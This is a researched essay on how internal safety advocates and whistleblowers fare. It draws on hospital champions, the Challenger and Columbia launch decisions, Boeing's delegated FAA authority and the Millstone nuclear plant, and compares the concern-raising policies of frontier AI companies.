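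### What champions achieved in hospitals

Much older research on how organisations adopt new technology gives internal advocates a central role. Donald Schön wrote in 1963 that a new idea "either finds a champion or dies". A champion is someone who takes up an innovation as a personal cause and works to overcome indifference or resistance to it. In *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared 25 champions with 25 similar people who were not champions. The champions took more risks and used a wider range of tactics to influence others, but the comparison doesn't show that their projects would have failed without them.

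The largest body of evidence on champions comes from medicine. Edward Miech and colleagues, in *Inside Help* (2018), reviewed 199 articles on champions in healthcare. Individual studies consistently found that champions helped hospitals and clinics put new practices into use. But only four of the studies assigned champions at random, so in the others, hospitals with champions may also have had better managers or more money. Researchers also defined "champion" in very different ways, and most recorded only whether one was present, so the review supports having champions more strongly than it explains what they should do.

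Katherine Kellogg's *Operating Room* (2009) gets closer to an explanation. She spent 15 months observing two American hospitals after new rules limited trainee surgeons to 80 hours of work a week. To meet the limit, junior trainees were supposed to hand their evening work to a night team and go home. Senior managers at both hospitals supported the change, but many experienced surgeons and trainees opposed it because they believed a good surgeon stays until the patient's care is finished.

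Trainees began to hand over their work at only one of the two hospitals. Kellogg traced the difference to what she called relational spaces. At that hospital, reformers of different ranks could meet regularly, away from the people defending the old system, and work out together how to make the handovers happen. A junior trainee who faced an angry superior knew that more senior reformers would back her. Reformers at the other hospital had no such space, so each acted largely alone.

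Two hospitals are a small sample, but comparing them is useful because they had the same rule and similar support from senior leaders. The comparison suggests that a safety evaluator may gain more from meeting regularly in private with sympathetic engineers and product managers than from better slides. The advocates in Duran and colleagues' study seem to hold a similar view. Several called networks essential, and one said the work was impossible without some kind of collective action.

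A safety rule can have little effect without this local effort, as the surgical checklist shows. In the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, a local investigator led the project at each of the eight hospitals. Deaths roughly halved, and complications fell from 11% to 7% of patients. Even there, staff carried out all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Across Ontario, deaths hardly changed after hospitals introduced the checklist.

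In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, yet the complication rate fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%. Reported use alone would have made the programme look successful. The studies don't prove that local leadership caused the difference in their results. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to its results. The Ontario study covered only the three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, which may have been too short for habits to change.

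A later voluntary programme in South Carolina coached hospital teams on introducing the checklist properly. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, with no clear change at 44 others. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably already better run, but the result fits the view that somebody has to get staff to do the checks and that announcing them achieves little.

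### Unpaid work, exhaustion and career risk

Much of this work is unpaid. Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews, so the time they spent on safety could count against them as time away from their official jobs.

Advocates told Duran and colleagues that the work was exhausting and that leaders' repeated refusals of their requests hurt their self-esteem. Some had heard executives praise responsible AI but never saw it in the company's formal objectives. None had training in negotiation. One coped by working mainly with people who already cared, because talking to those who didn't was draining. Ali and colleagues found the same thing, and some ethics workers in their study gave up entirely on indifferent teams.

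Avoiding the teams least interested in safety makes sense for an individual advocate, but it's bad for the company because those teams then get the least attention from the people who might find their mistakes. A manager can correct this by assigning reviewers to products according to risk, so that an advocate doesn't have to choose between conserving her stamina and working on the worst-run project.

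The career risk is harder to measure, since people who fear for their jobs also avoid talking to researchers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. One man, whom they call Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to spot a serious problem just before a launch one day and have to blow the whistle, and he saw nothing at the company to protect him if he did.

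Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Personal experience can make an advocate more persuasive, as some told Duran and colleagues, but it also gives opponents an excuse to treat a technical objection as a personal grievance.

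Rank also matters. In one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. In another, four part-time interns made up the whole red team. Many testers also had to look at violent or sexual material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Some testers relied on one another for support, which added to their burden when a colleague was also struggling.

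Staying quiet can also leave people with regrets. In a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, more than half of 421 software developers regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The survey was about software in general, and regret can mean anything from mild discomfort to real distress, but the result suggests that far more people have doubts than become advocates.

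When so few people do the work, a programme can depend on one of them. Before the workshop at Jarvers' start-up, its AI governance existed mainly in his head and in documents that few colleagues read. Some of the people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations within about a year. If such a person leaves, the company loses her knowledge of past decisions and the trust she has built, and it may not notice until a product team needs an answer. A company can reduce this risk by putting the work in two people's job descriptions and having them record why they approved or objected to each product. This also makes the advocate easier to replace, which could reduce her influence. She may reasonably want a written right to be heard in return.

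### Do advocates make weak programmes look better?

Some critics think internal advocates do harm by staying. They call many corporate programmes ethics washing, meaning that a company invents or exaggerates its concern about AI's effects to protect its reputation. On this view, a sincere and likeable advocate is especially useful to such a programme, because journalists can interview her and recruits can admire her team while the company releases the products it was going to release anyway.

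Some evidence supports the critics. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure does not show how many recommendations were ignored, because it would include an auditor who had only one out of 20 ignored. But the same researchers also saw companies create ethics teams without the authority to require changes before launch, which is roughly what the critics would predict.

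The tools advocates use may add to the problem. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argued that standard practices such as model cards (short documents describing a model and its performance) favour concerns that can be quantified. In Widder's view, these practices make AI ethics look like a legitimate technical field, but at the expense of people who know about a harm from living with it. Advocates in the other studies felt this pressure to quantify. When one wanted to study inclusion and sustainability, her boss asked how much carbon the research would remove, which she said was impossible to answer.

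Ali and colleagues thought the charge of ethics washing was too simple. Their interviewees did change some products, but success depended on who was on the product team, personal relationships and how close the launch was, so a serious problem could be fixed in one product and ignored in the next. If the advocates had all resigned in disgust, those fixes would have been lost, and it is far from clear that the companies would have replaced them with anything stronger.

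Duran and colleagues also defended the advocates. They argued that formal policies can't specify how to apply a principle to every product, and that someone has to work it out with each team. Two of them worked for a company with such a programme, so they had some reason to see its value, but their argument also holds for the hospitals, where the checklist alone was not enough.

Whether an advocate improves a safety programme or only makes it look good probably varies by company, and she may struggle to tell which she is doing because pleasant meetings feel like progress. She could keep a list of what she asked for and what the company then did. If a year of requests led to training courses and kind words but no changed or delayed product, that would suggest the critics are right about her company. The list would still miss problems that engineers avoided because they knew she would ask about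 them.

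## What happened in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power when insiders objected?

The public rarely learns what an advocate inside an AI company asked for or who refused. Spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power have better records, because official investigators could question witnesses and read internal messages. In a few cases, readers can trace an objection from the engineer who raised it to the person who made the decision, sometimes hour by hour.

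### Challenger: the night before the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas leak through. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

NASA already knew that the booster joint was a problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that in July 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, NASA had imposed a launch constraint, which barred later flights unless it was waived. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The two levels of management above his centre did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

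On the afternoon before the launch, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C). He called a meeting of engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, who had studied the seals. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and make them seal too slowly. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald wanted engineers to make the decision, so he asked for Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to be involved.

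Thiokol first raised the concern with Marshall at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took it as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. He testified that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his.

A second teleconference began at 8:45 pm. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that such a rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

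Thiokol's people then asked for five minutes off the call to talk among themselves, and took about 30. Boisjoly showed photographs of soot that had blown past the seals on the coldest flight, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

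When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing at the launch site, where NASA staff told him the decision was not his concern. Around 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about rough seas that could keep ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

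### How the burden of proof moved

Before a normal flight, Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he recognised the change only days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Marshall's managers had asked him to quantify the danger, but he couldn't because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October.

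The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so nobody could prove whether the joint would hold. The launch would have been stopped if NASA had required proof of safety, but it went ahead because the engineers were expected to prove danger instead.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. Their charts focused on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had launched at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. They needed to compare these flights with the undamaged ones. The commission later found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports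 the statistician Edward Tufte's view that the full data would probably have changed the decision, but notes that it is unclear how much of it anyone had gathered in one place by then.

The managers gave a more favourable account of the evening. Mason and Lund remembered a calm, rational discussion of an uncertain question. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and pointed to tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Hardy said nobody had stopped anyone from speaking. But the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's own history, says this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident since. Diane Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance gives more weight to years of accepted O-ring damage than to that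 evening.

A separate warning failed because it was vague. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), worried that ice on the pad could damage it. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's leaders thought they had advised against launching, but Aldrich thought the company had a reservation and wasn't asking him to stop. Although the ice did not cause the accident, the commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and criticised NASA for again seeming to demand proof that launching was unsafe.

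### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. NASA's engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. Military satellites or telescopes might have photographed the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that engineers and managers had asked for such pictures three times. The board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to the text of its report on Spaceflight Now.

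Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, made the first request, to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor, made the second by phoning Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made the third, to his own engineering managers. He had earlier emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, but got no answer, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

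Hale and Austin each informally asked the Defense Department about getting pictures. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed them, but she did not ask Rocha's team. The people she did ask knew of no formal requirement, so she had the request cancelled.

His team then learned that it would have to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but only the pictures could have proved that the damage was serious enough to make them mandatory. The team instead used a computer model that engineers had tested only on far smaller pieces of debris. As on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that there was danger.

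Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and quoted the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it up the hierarchy, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Pictures might not have saved the crew. In a study for the board, NASA concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have reached them in time if managers had recognised the damage early and everything had gone well. A repair in orbit looked much riskier. Still, the refusal to get pictures meant that NASA had no chance to try either option.

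NASA also had a safety organisation whose job was to catch such problems. CAIB found that the safety staff failed to provide "checks and balances" because they did not speak up. Many of them relied on funding from the programme they were meant to check, so the programme formally had a second opinion but in practice got little independent review.

### What became of NASA's independent authority

The board proposed an independent technical authority, a body of engineers responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this body could grant waivers, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and Ham could not have treated the foam strike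 as routine on her own authority.

By early 2005 NASA had given authority over technical standards and waivers to its chief engineer, who delegated it by field to named specialists called technical warrant holders. In 2006 Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's administrator the year before, replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the directors and engineering departments of NASA's centres. Engineers, safety staff and medical staff each had a line of technical authority separate from the project managers' line. This put the authority closer to the work and the people who understood it, but also gave more of it to centres that wanted their projects to succeed.

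The first hard test came in June 2006, before Discovery's July flight. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men accepted that the main risk was to the vehicle rather than the crew, and Discovery flew safely. The authority was therefore weaker than the board had wanted, because an administrator with a schedule to keep could accept the risk himself. But Griffin knew exactly what he was overruling, unlike Moore and Aldrich in 1986.

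In February 2009, NASA postponed a launch after engineering and safety staff opposed flying in a review that lasted more than half a day. A small hydrogen valve had broken on an earlier flight, and engineers could not yet show that a similar break would be harmless on the next one. The burden of proof was once again on the people who wanted to fly. NASA did more tests and launched in March.

NASA's project rules still provide for separate lines of technical authority, with funding that does not come from the project under review. Much of the independence outlasted the shuttle program, but the sole control of waivers that CAIB had proposed did not.

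### Boeing: employees who act for the regulator

Columbia's engineers had no outside regulator to turn to. Boeing has one, but the regulator relies on Boeing's own employees for much of its work.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each aircraft design and confirm that every finished aircraft is safe to fly, but it does not have enough staff to do all of this itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA therefore delegates some of the work through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing runs a unit of more than 1,000 people who inspect parts, witness tests, approve designs and issue certificates for the FAA. In this work, the law treats them as the FAA's representatives and requires them to act independently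 of Boeing, although Boeing pays their salaries.

These employees have a real decision right, because they can withhold an approval that Boeing needs, but it is difficult to use it against colleagues and managers. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived undue pressure. According to the committee's 2020 report, several FAA specialists objected that fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. FAA managers sided with Boeing, partly because a change so late in the design would be impractical. The cables did not cause either crash.

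Congress then ordered an expert review of the system. The panel began work in March 2023, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, gives Boeing some credit for moving the unit's administration away from the company's design engineers and business divisions in 2021. That change reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

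But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used for furloughs. Some members of the unit said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or moved them to work they had not asked for. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also helped judge that engineer's work for the FAA. Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one.

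The reporting system had a similar weakness, because a manager could end up investigating a complaint from within their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting portal, would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. Concerns raised this way did not always reach the company's safety system, so they could be lost if the manager did nothing. People who did file reports often heard nothing back. FAA staff also described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members without consulting them.

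These findings come mostly from interviews and surveys, and the panel did not estimate how often retaliation happened. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. Boeing said there was "more work to do" and promised to learn from the findings, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone.

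### What had changed at Boeing by 2026

The FAA took away only part of Boeing's delegated authority. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each 787. In May 2025 it renewed the wider delegation for three years. *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House* (Gill, 2025) reports that the FAA had considered whether Boeing protected unit members from interference.

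From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates on alternating weeks. Both were checking the same kinds of aircraft from the same factories, so the weeks could be usefully compared. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind an earlier attempt to do this in 2023, and only three inspections in the case of the 787.

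The comparison was a better basis for returning authority than a clean accident record, but it tested the aircraft rather than whether employees felt free to object. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* notes that the FAA said in 2025 it would check whether Boeing's staff felt safe reporting problems. In its July 2026 announcement, the FAA promised to keep assessing the safety culture but gave no results on fear of retaliation, so the announcement does not show whether the problem that the panel described has shrunk.

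The FAA has kept other controls. As of 23 November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from its new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

### Millstone: when the treatment of staff became a condition of restart

George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut, found in 1992 that the plant was violating the conditions of the safety analysis for one of its three reactors. When the reactor shut down for refuelling, workers moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool, although the analysis assumed they would normally move only about a third. They sometimes began 65 hours after shutdown instead of waiting the required 250. Starting early avoided days of lost production, but it put more heat into the pool than the cooling system was designed to handle if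 something failed.

Galatis kept raising the issue inside the company, Northeast Utilities, for well over a year. He then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and in August 1995 he joined a formal petition against the plant. *Nuclear Warriors*, Eric Pooley's Time cover story of March 1996, reported that colleagues had shunned Galatis and that NRC staff had known about the fuel moves for years. The practice was common at other plants, and the NRC later approved a version of it at Millstone. Galatis objected that the plant had done it without first showing that it was safe.

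The company had earlier retaliated against Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised a different safety problem, and in 1993 the NRC fined it $100,000 for doing so. The fine was much less than the cost of a few days' lost production, and complaints continued. In 1996 an NRC review group found that for several years Millstone's managers had not tolerated dissent or welcomed questions.

By the end of March 1996, all three reactors were shut down. The NRC required a vote by its commissioners before any restart. In August it ordered the company to have outside engineers verify that departures from the plant's approved design had been found and corrected. In October it ordered the company to produce a comprehensive plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to have an independent third party, acceptable to the NRC, oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed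 staff, watched how managers handled complaints, and reported to both the NRC and the company.

The goal was a safety conscious work environment. The NRC uses this term for a workplace that encourages employees to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and where managers review those concerns promptly, give them the right priority, resolve them and tell the person who raised them what happened. At Millstone the company had to show that:

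- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- line managers resolved them effectively;
- a separate employee concerns programme worked for people who did not trust their managers;
- senior managers could recognise and deal with retaliation.

*Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* (2001), by John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka, describes a recovery that did not go smoothly. In 1997, with the overseers already in place, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. An investigation found that the company had handled the dismissals badly, and the company set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary action before it took effect. Managers now had to explain in advance why a punishment was not retaliation, whereas previously the employee had to prove afterwards that it was.

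The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, when it also ended the order on employee concerns. The company never restarted the third, the one Galatis had complained about. The treatment of staff was only part of the reason for the long shutdown, because the plant also had many technical faults to correct. But this is the only case here in which a regulator refused to let a company resume its business until it had dealt with how managers treated people who objected.

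### What made the difference

| Case | Decision right | Independence | Evidence required | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's managers could in effect block the launch; its engineers could only advise | Low: the engineers answered to managers who wanted to keep NASA's business | Proof that cold made the launch unsafe | None before the launch |
| Columbia | The mission's managers could approve or cancel the pictures | Low: safety staff relied on the programme for money | A "mandatory" need for pictures | None during the flight |
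| Boeing's delegated work | Unit members can withhold an approval | Partial: independent in law, but Boeing pays them | Boeing must show that it meets the rules | The FAA can take work back, and did |
| Millstone after 1996 | NRC commissioners voted on restart | High: outside overseers acceptable to the NRC | The company had to show that staff could raise concerns | The reactors stayed shut until the NRC agreed |

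The right to block a decision was not enough on its own. Hardy had said that NASA would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the flight by repeating its objection from two hours earlier. Its managers gave up that power because they wanted to keep NASA as a customer. Boeing's unit members can also say no, and the panel's findings on pay and assignments explain why some of them might hesitate to do so.

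Independence without a say in the outcome would not have been much better. A consultant with secure pay could have told Ham that the pictures mattered, and she could still have cancelled them. The more successful arrangements gave objectors both independence and a say, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to proceed, as NASA did in 2009 and the NRC did at Millstone.

The Millstone reforms had force because an outside regulator, the NRC, enforced them, but it acted late. Galatis found the problem four years before the NRC's orders, and most of the pressure came after his petition and the Time article. Regulators also bargain with the companies they oversee. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of December so that inspectors could look for cracks, then accepted the company's offer to run until mid-February. After the plant shut, workers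 found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### How far the analogy goes

These cases became famous because something went badly wrong, which makes managers look less willing to listen than they may have been. Suppose engineers across an industry make 1,000 serious objections, managers accept 900 and overrule 100, and four of the refusals end in accidents. Investigators who study only those four will find an ignored warning every time, even though managers accepted nine in ten objections. They will learn nothing about the other 96 refusals, some of which were probably right, or about how many of the 900 accepted objections caused unnecessary delays.

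Successful objections leave fewer records than failed ones. The postponed launch of 2009 produced some NASA case studies and a few news stories, while Challenger produced a presidential commission. If an engineer informally persuades her manager to replace a part, there may be no record. The accident reports are therefore good evidence of how an objection can fail, but not of how often that happens.

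Hindsight also makes the right warning easier to pick out. The engineers who opposed the launch were correct about the O-rings, while the concern about ice that Rockwell raised a few hours later turned out to be unrelated to the accident. Aldrich would have had to judge both warnings without knowing that. The investigators' preferred remedies are also unproven. No randomised trial tested an independent technical authority at NASA, and the shuttle's later safe flights may owe as much to changes in the fuel tank and new inspections in orbit as to that remedy.

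The largest difference is that AI lacks settled standards. Galatis could check the plant's practices against its licence, and Boeing's unit members can check a part against an approved design. Frontier AI companies mostly set their own danger thresholds, and their policies differ. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous may first have to win an argument about what "too dangerous" means. People in older industries also argue about standards, but McDonald and Mulloy at least had a specification to refer to when they disagreed on the night before the launch. McDonald said that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F, and Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F.

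AI models also change within months, whereas an aircraft design may stay in service for decades, so standards for AI have less time to settle. But a company that has doubts about an unreleased model can usually stop using it and wait for more evidence, though this takes time and money. Columbia's managers could not wait indefinitely, because the damaged shuttle was already in orbit and its crew had a limited supply of air.

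## What happens to a concern raised inside an AI company?

George Galatis spent well over a year raising his concern inside Northeast Utilities before he went to the regulator. Most whistleblowers also raise their concerns internally first. In about 75% of the successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, the person had gone to their employer first, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, expects the share to be at least as high there.

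### From noticing to appeal

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier AI company reads that a new model, due for release in nine days, has passed its cyberattack test. She notices that the report covers 80 tasks, while the previous model's covered 100. The test software had crashed on the 20 hardest tasks, and somebody had left them out.

She enters the problem in the team's issue tracker. Her manager agrees with her but wants to rerun the tasks after the release, so she goes to the compliance office. Compliance asks an expert whether the gap matters, but that expert heads the team that wrote the report. Compliance decides the right people have already considered the matter and tells her the review is over. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her, but the release committee never learns about the 20 tasks.

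| Stage | How the concern can get lost | Record that lets someone check later |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody compares the two reports | Raw test logs, with a list of everything left out |
| Recording | She mentions it only in conversation | A dated entry that nobody can quietly edit |
| Telling a manager | The manager softens or postpones it | The manager's written answer, with a date for the fix |
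| Internal escalation | She doesn't know the channel, or compliance mislabels the concern | Her own words beside the label compliance gave them |
| Investigation | The investigator relies on the people who made the mistake | The names of those consulted and their part in the original work |
| Decision | The decision-maker sees only a summary | What the decision-maker received, and when |
| Feedback | She hears only that the case is closed | The reply to her, with reasons |
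| Appeal | Nobody else may reopen the case | The second reviewer's finding |

Small losses at each stage add up. If 90% of concerns get through each of the first six stages, only 53% get through all six.

The evaluator could get into trouble for keeping her own copy of the evidence. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes taking company documents outside the company's IT system as theft, unless the law protects doing so. The best evidence therefore usually stays with the company, and an employee loses access to it on the day she leaves.

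### Why people keep quiet

Many concerns never reach a manager. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important problem with their bosses. Twelve of the 40 feared being seen as troublemakers or otherwise thought badly of, ten thought speaking up would be futile, and nine feared punishment. The sample is small, but it suggests people worry about their reputation at least as much as about losing their job.

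People also follow unspoken rules about when to speak. James Detert and Amy Edmondson described several in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Rodney Rocha followed the first rule when he didn't send his email about Columbia. The second could be especially harmful in AI safety, where the first sign of trouble may be a result nobody can explain yet.

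Employees have some reason to fear retaliation. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most whistleblowers start by reporting internally. If the 75% and 95% figures described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. The groups differ, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a higher risk for internal reporters makes sense because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

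An anonymous hotline may help an employee who is afraid to raise a concern, but it does little for one who thinks nothing will change. That employee needs to see that earlier concerns made a difference, for instance through a regular note to staff listing what people raised and what the company did about it.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement was giving the compliance team the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the old channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

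OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews people and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and its policy sets no deadline for it.

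The lighter process checks who made a decision and what they knew, but it doesn't require anyone to establish whether the decision was right. Compliance could close the hypothetical evaluator's case once it believed that the committee had seen the cyber results. There is still a reasonable argument for the lighter process, because safety concerns are often honest disagreements about uncertain evidence, and a formal investigation can make a colleague feel like a suspect.

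How a company classifies a concern could determine whether anyone formally investigates it. OpenAI lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who suspects that a breach was deliberate therefore has good reason to say so.

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies the company had not published when AIWI reviewed this one in December 2025. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. The officer would therefore receive most complaints about work he oversees.

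The other companies have published less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind publicly relies on Google's code of conduct, and Meta is still writing its procedure for AI risks. Some details about Google DeepMind and xAI come only from their own answers to the institute's survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| Company | Public policy | Who may use it | Anonymous reports | Who handles a safety concern | Route to the board |
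|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full | Employees, interns, contractors and other staff | Yes, with replies | Compliance, with experts | Compliance may escalate to the safety committee |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, through an outside provider | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | No separate channel for concerns about executives, by the institute's scoring |
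| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Employees and extended workforce | Yes, by its own account | Not public | Full marks from the institute for a separate channel |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Employees, under the planned procedure | Planned | Planned: governance function, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | None found |
| xAI | None | Not public | Yes, but no stated technical protection | Legal, human resources or a manager | None listed |
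| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | Employees | None found | Compliance officer | None found |
| Mistral | None, though it says it has one | Not public | Says it has a channel | Not public | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | None found | Not public | None found | Not public | None found |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all prohibit retaliation. OpenAI's definition includes subtle forms such as isolating someone. xAI told the institute that its policy did not specify forms of retaliation or penalties for it. The company does say that employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

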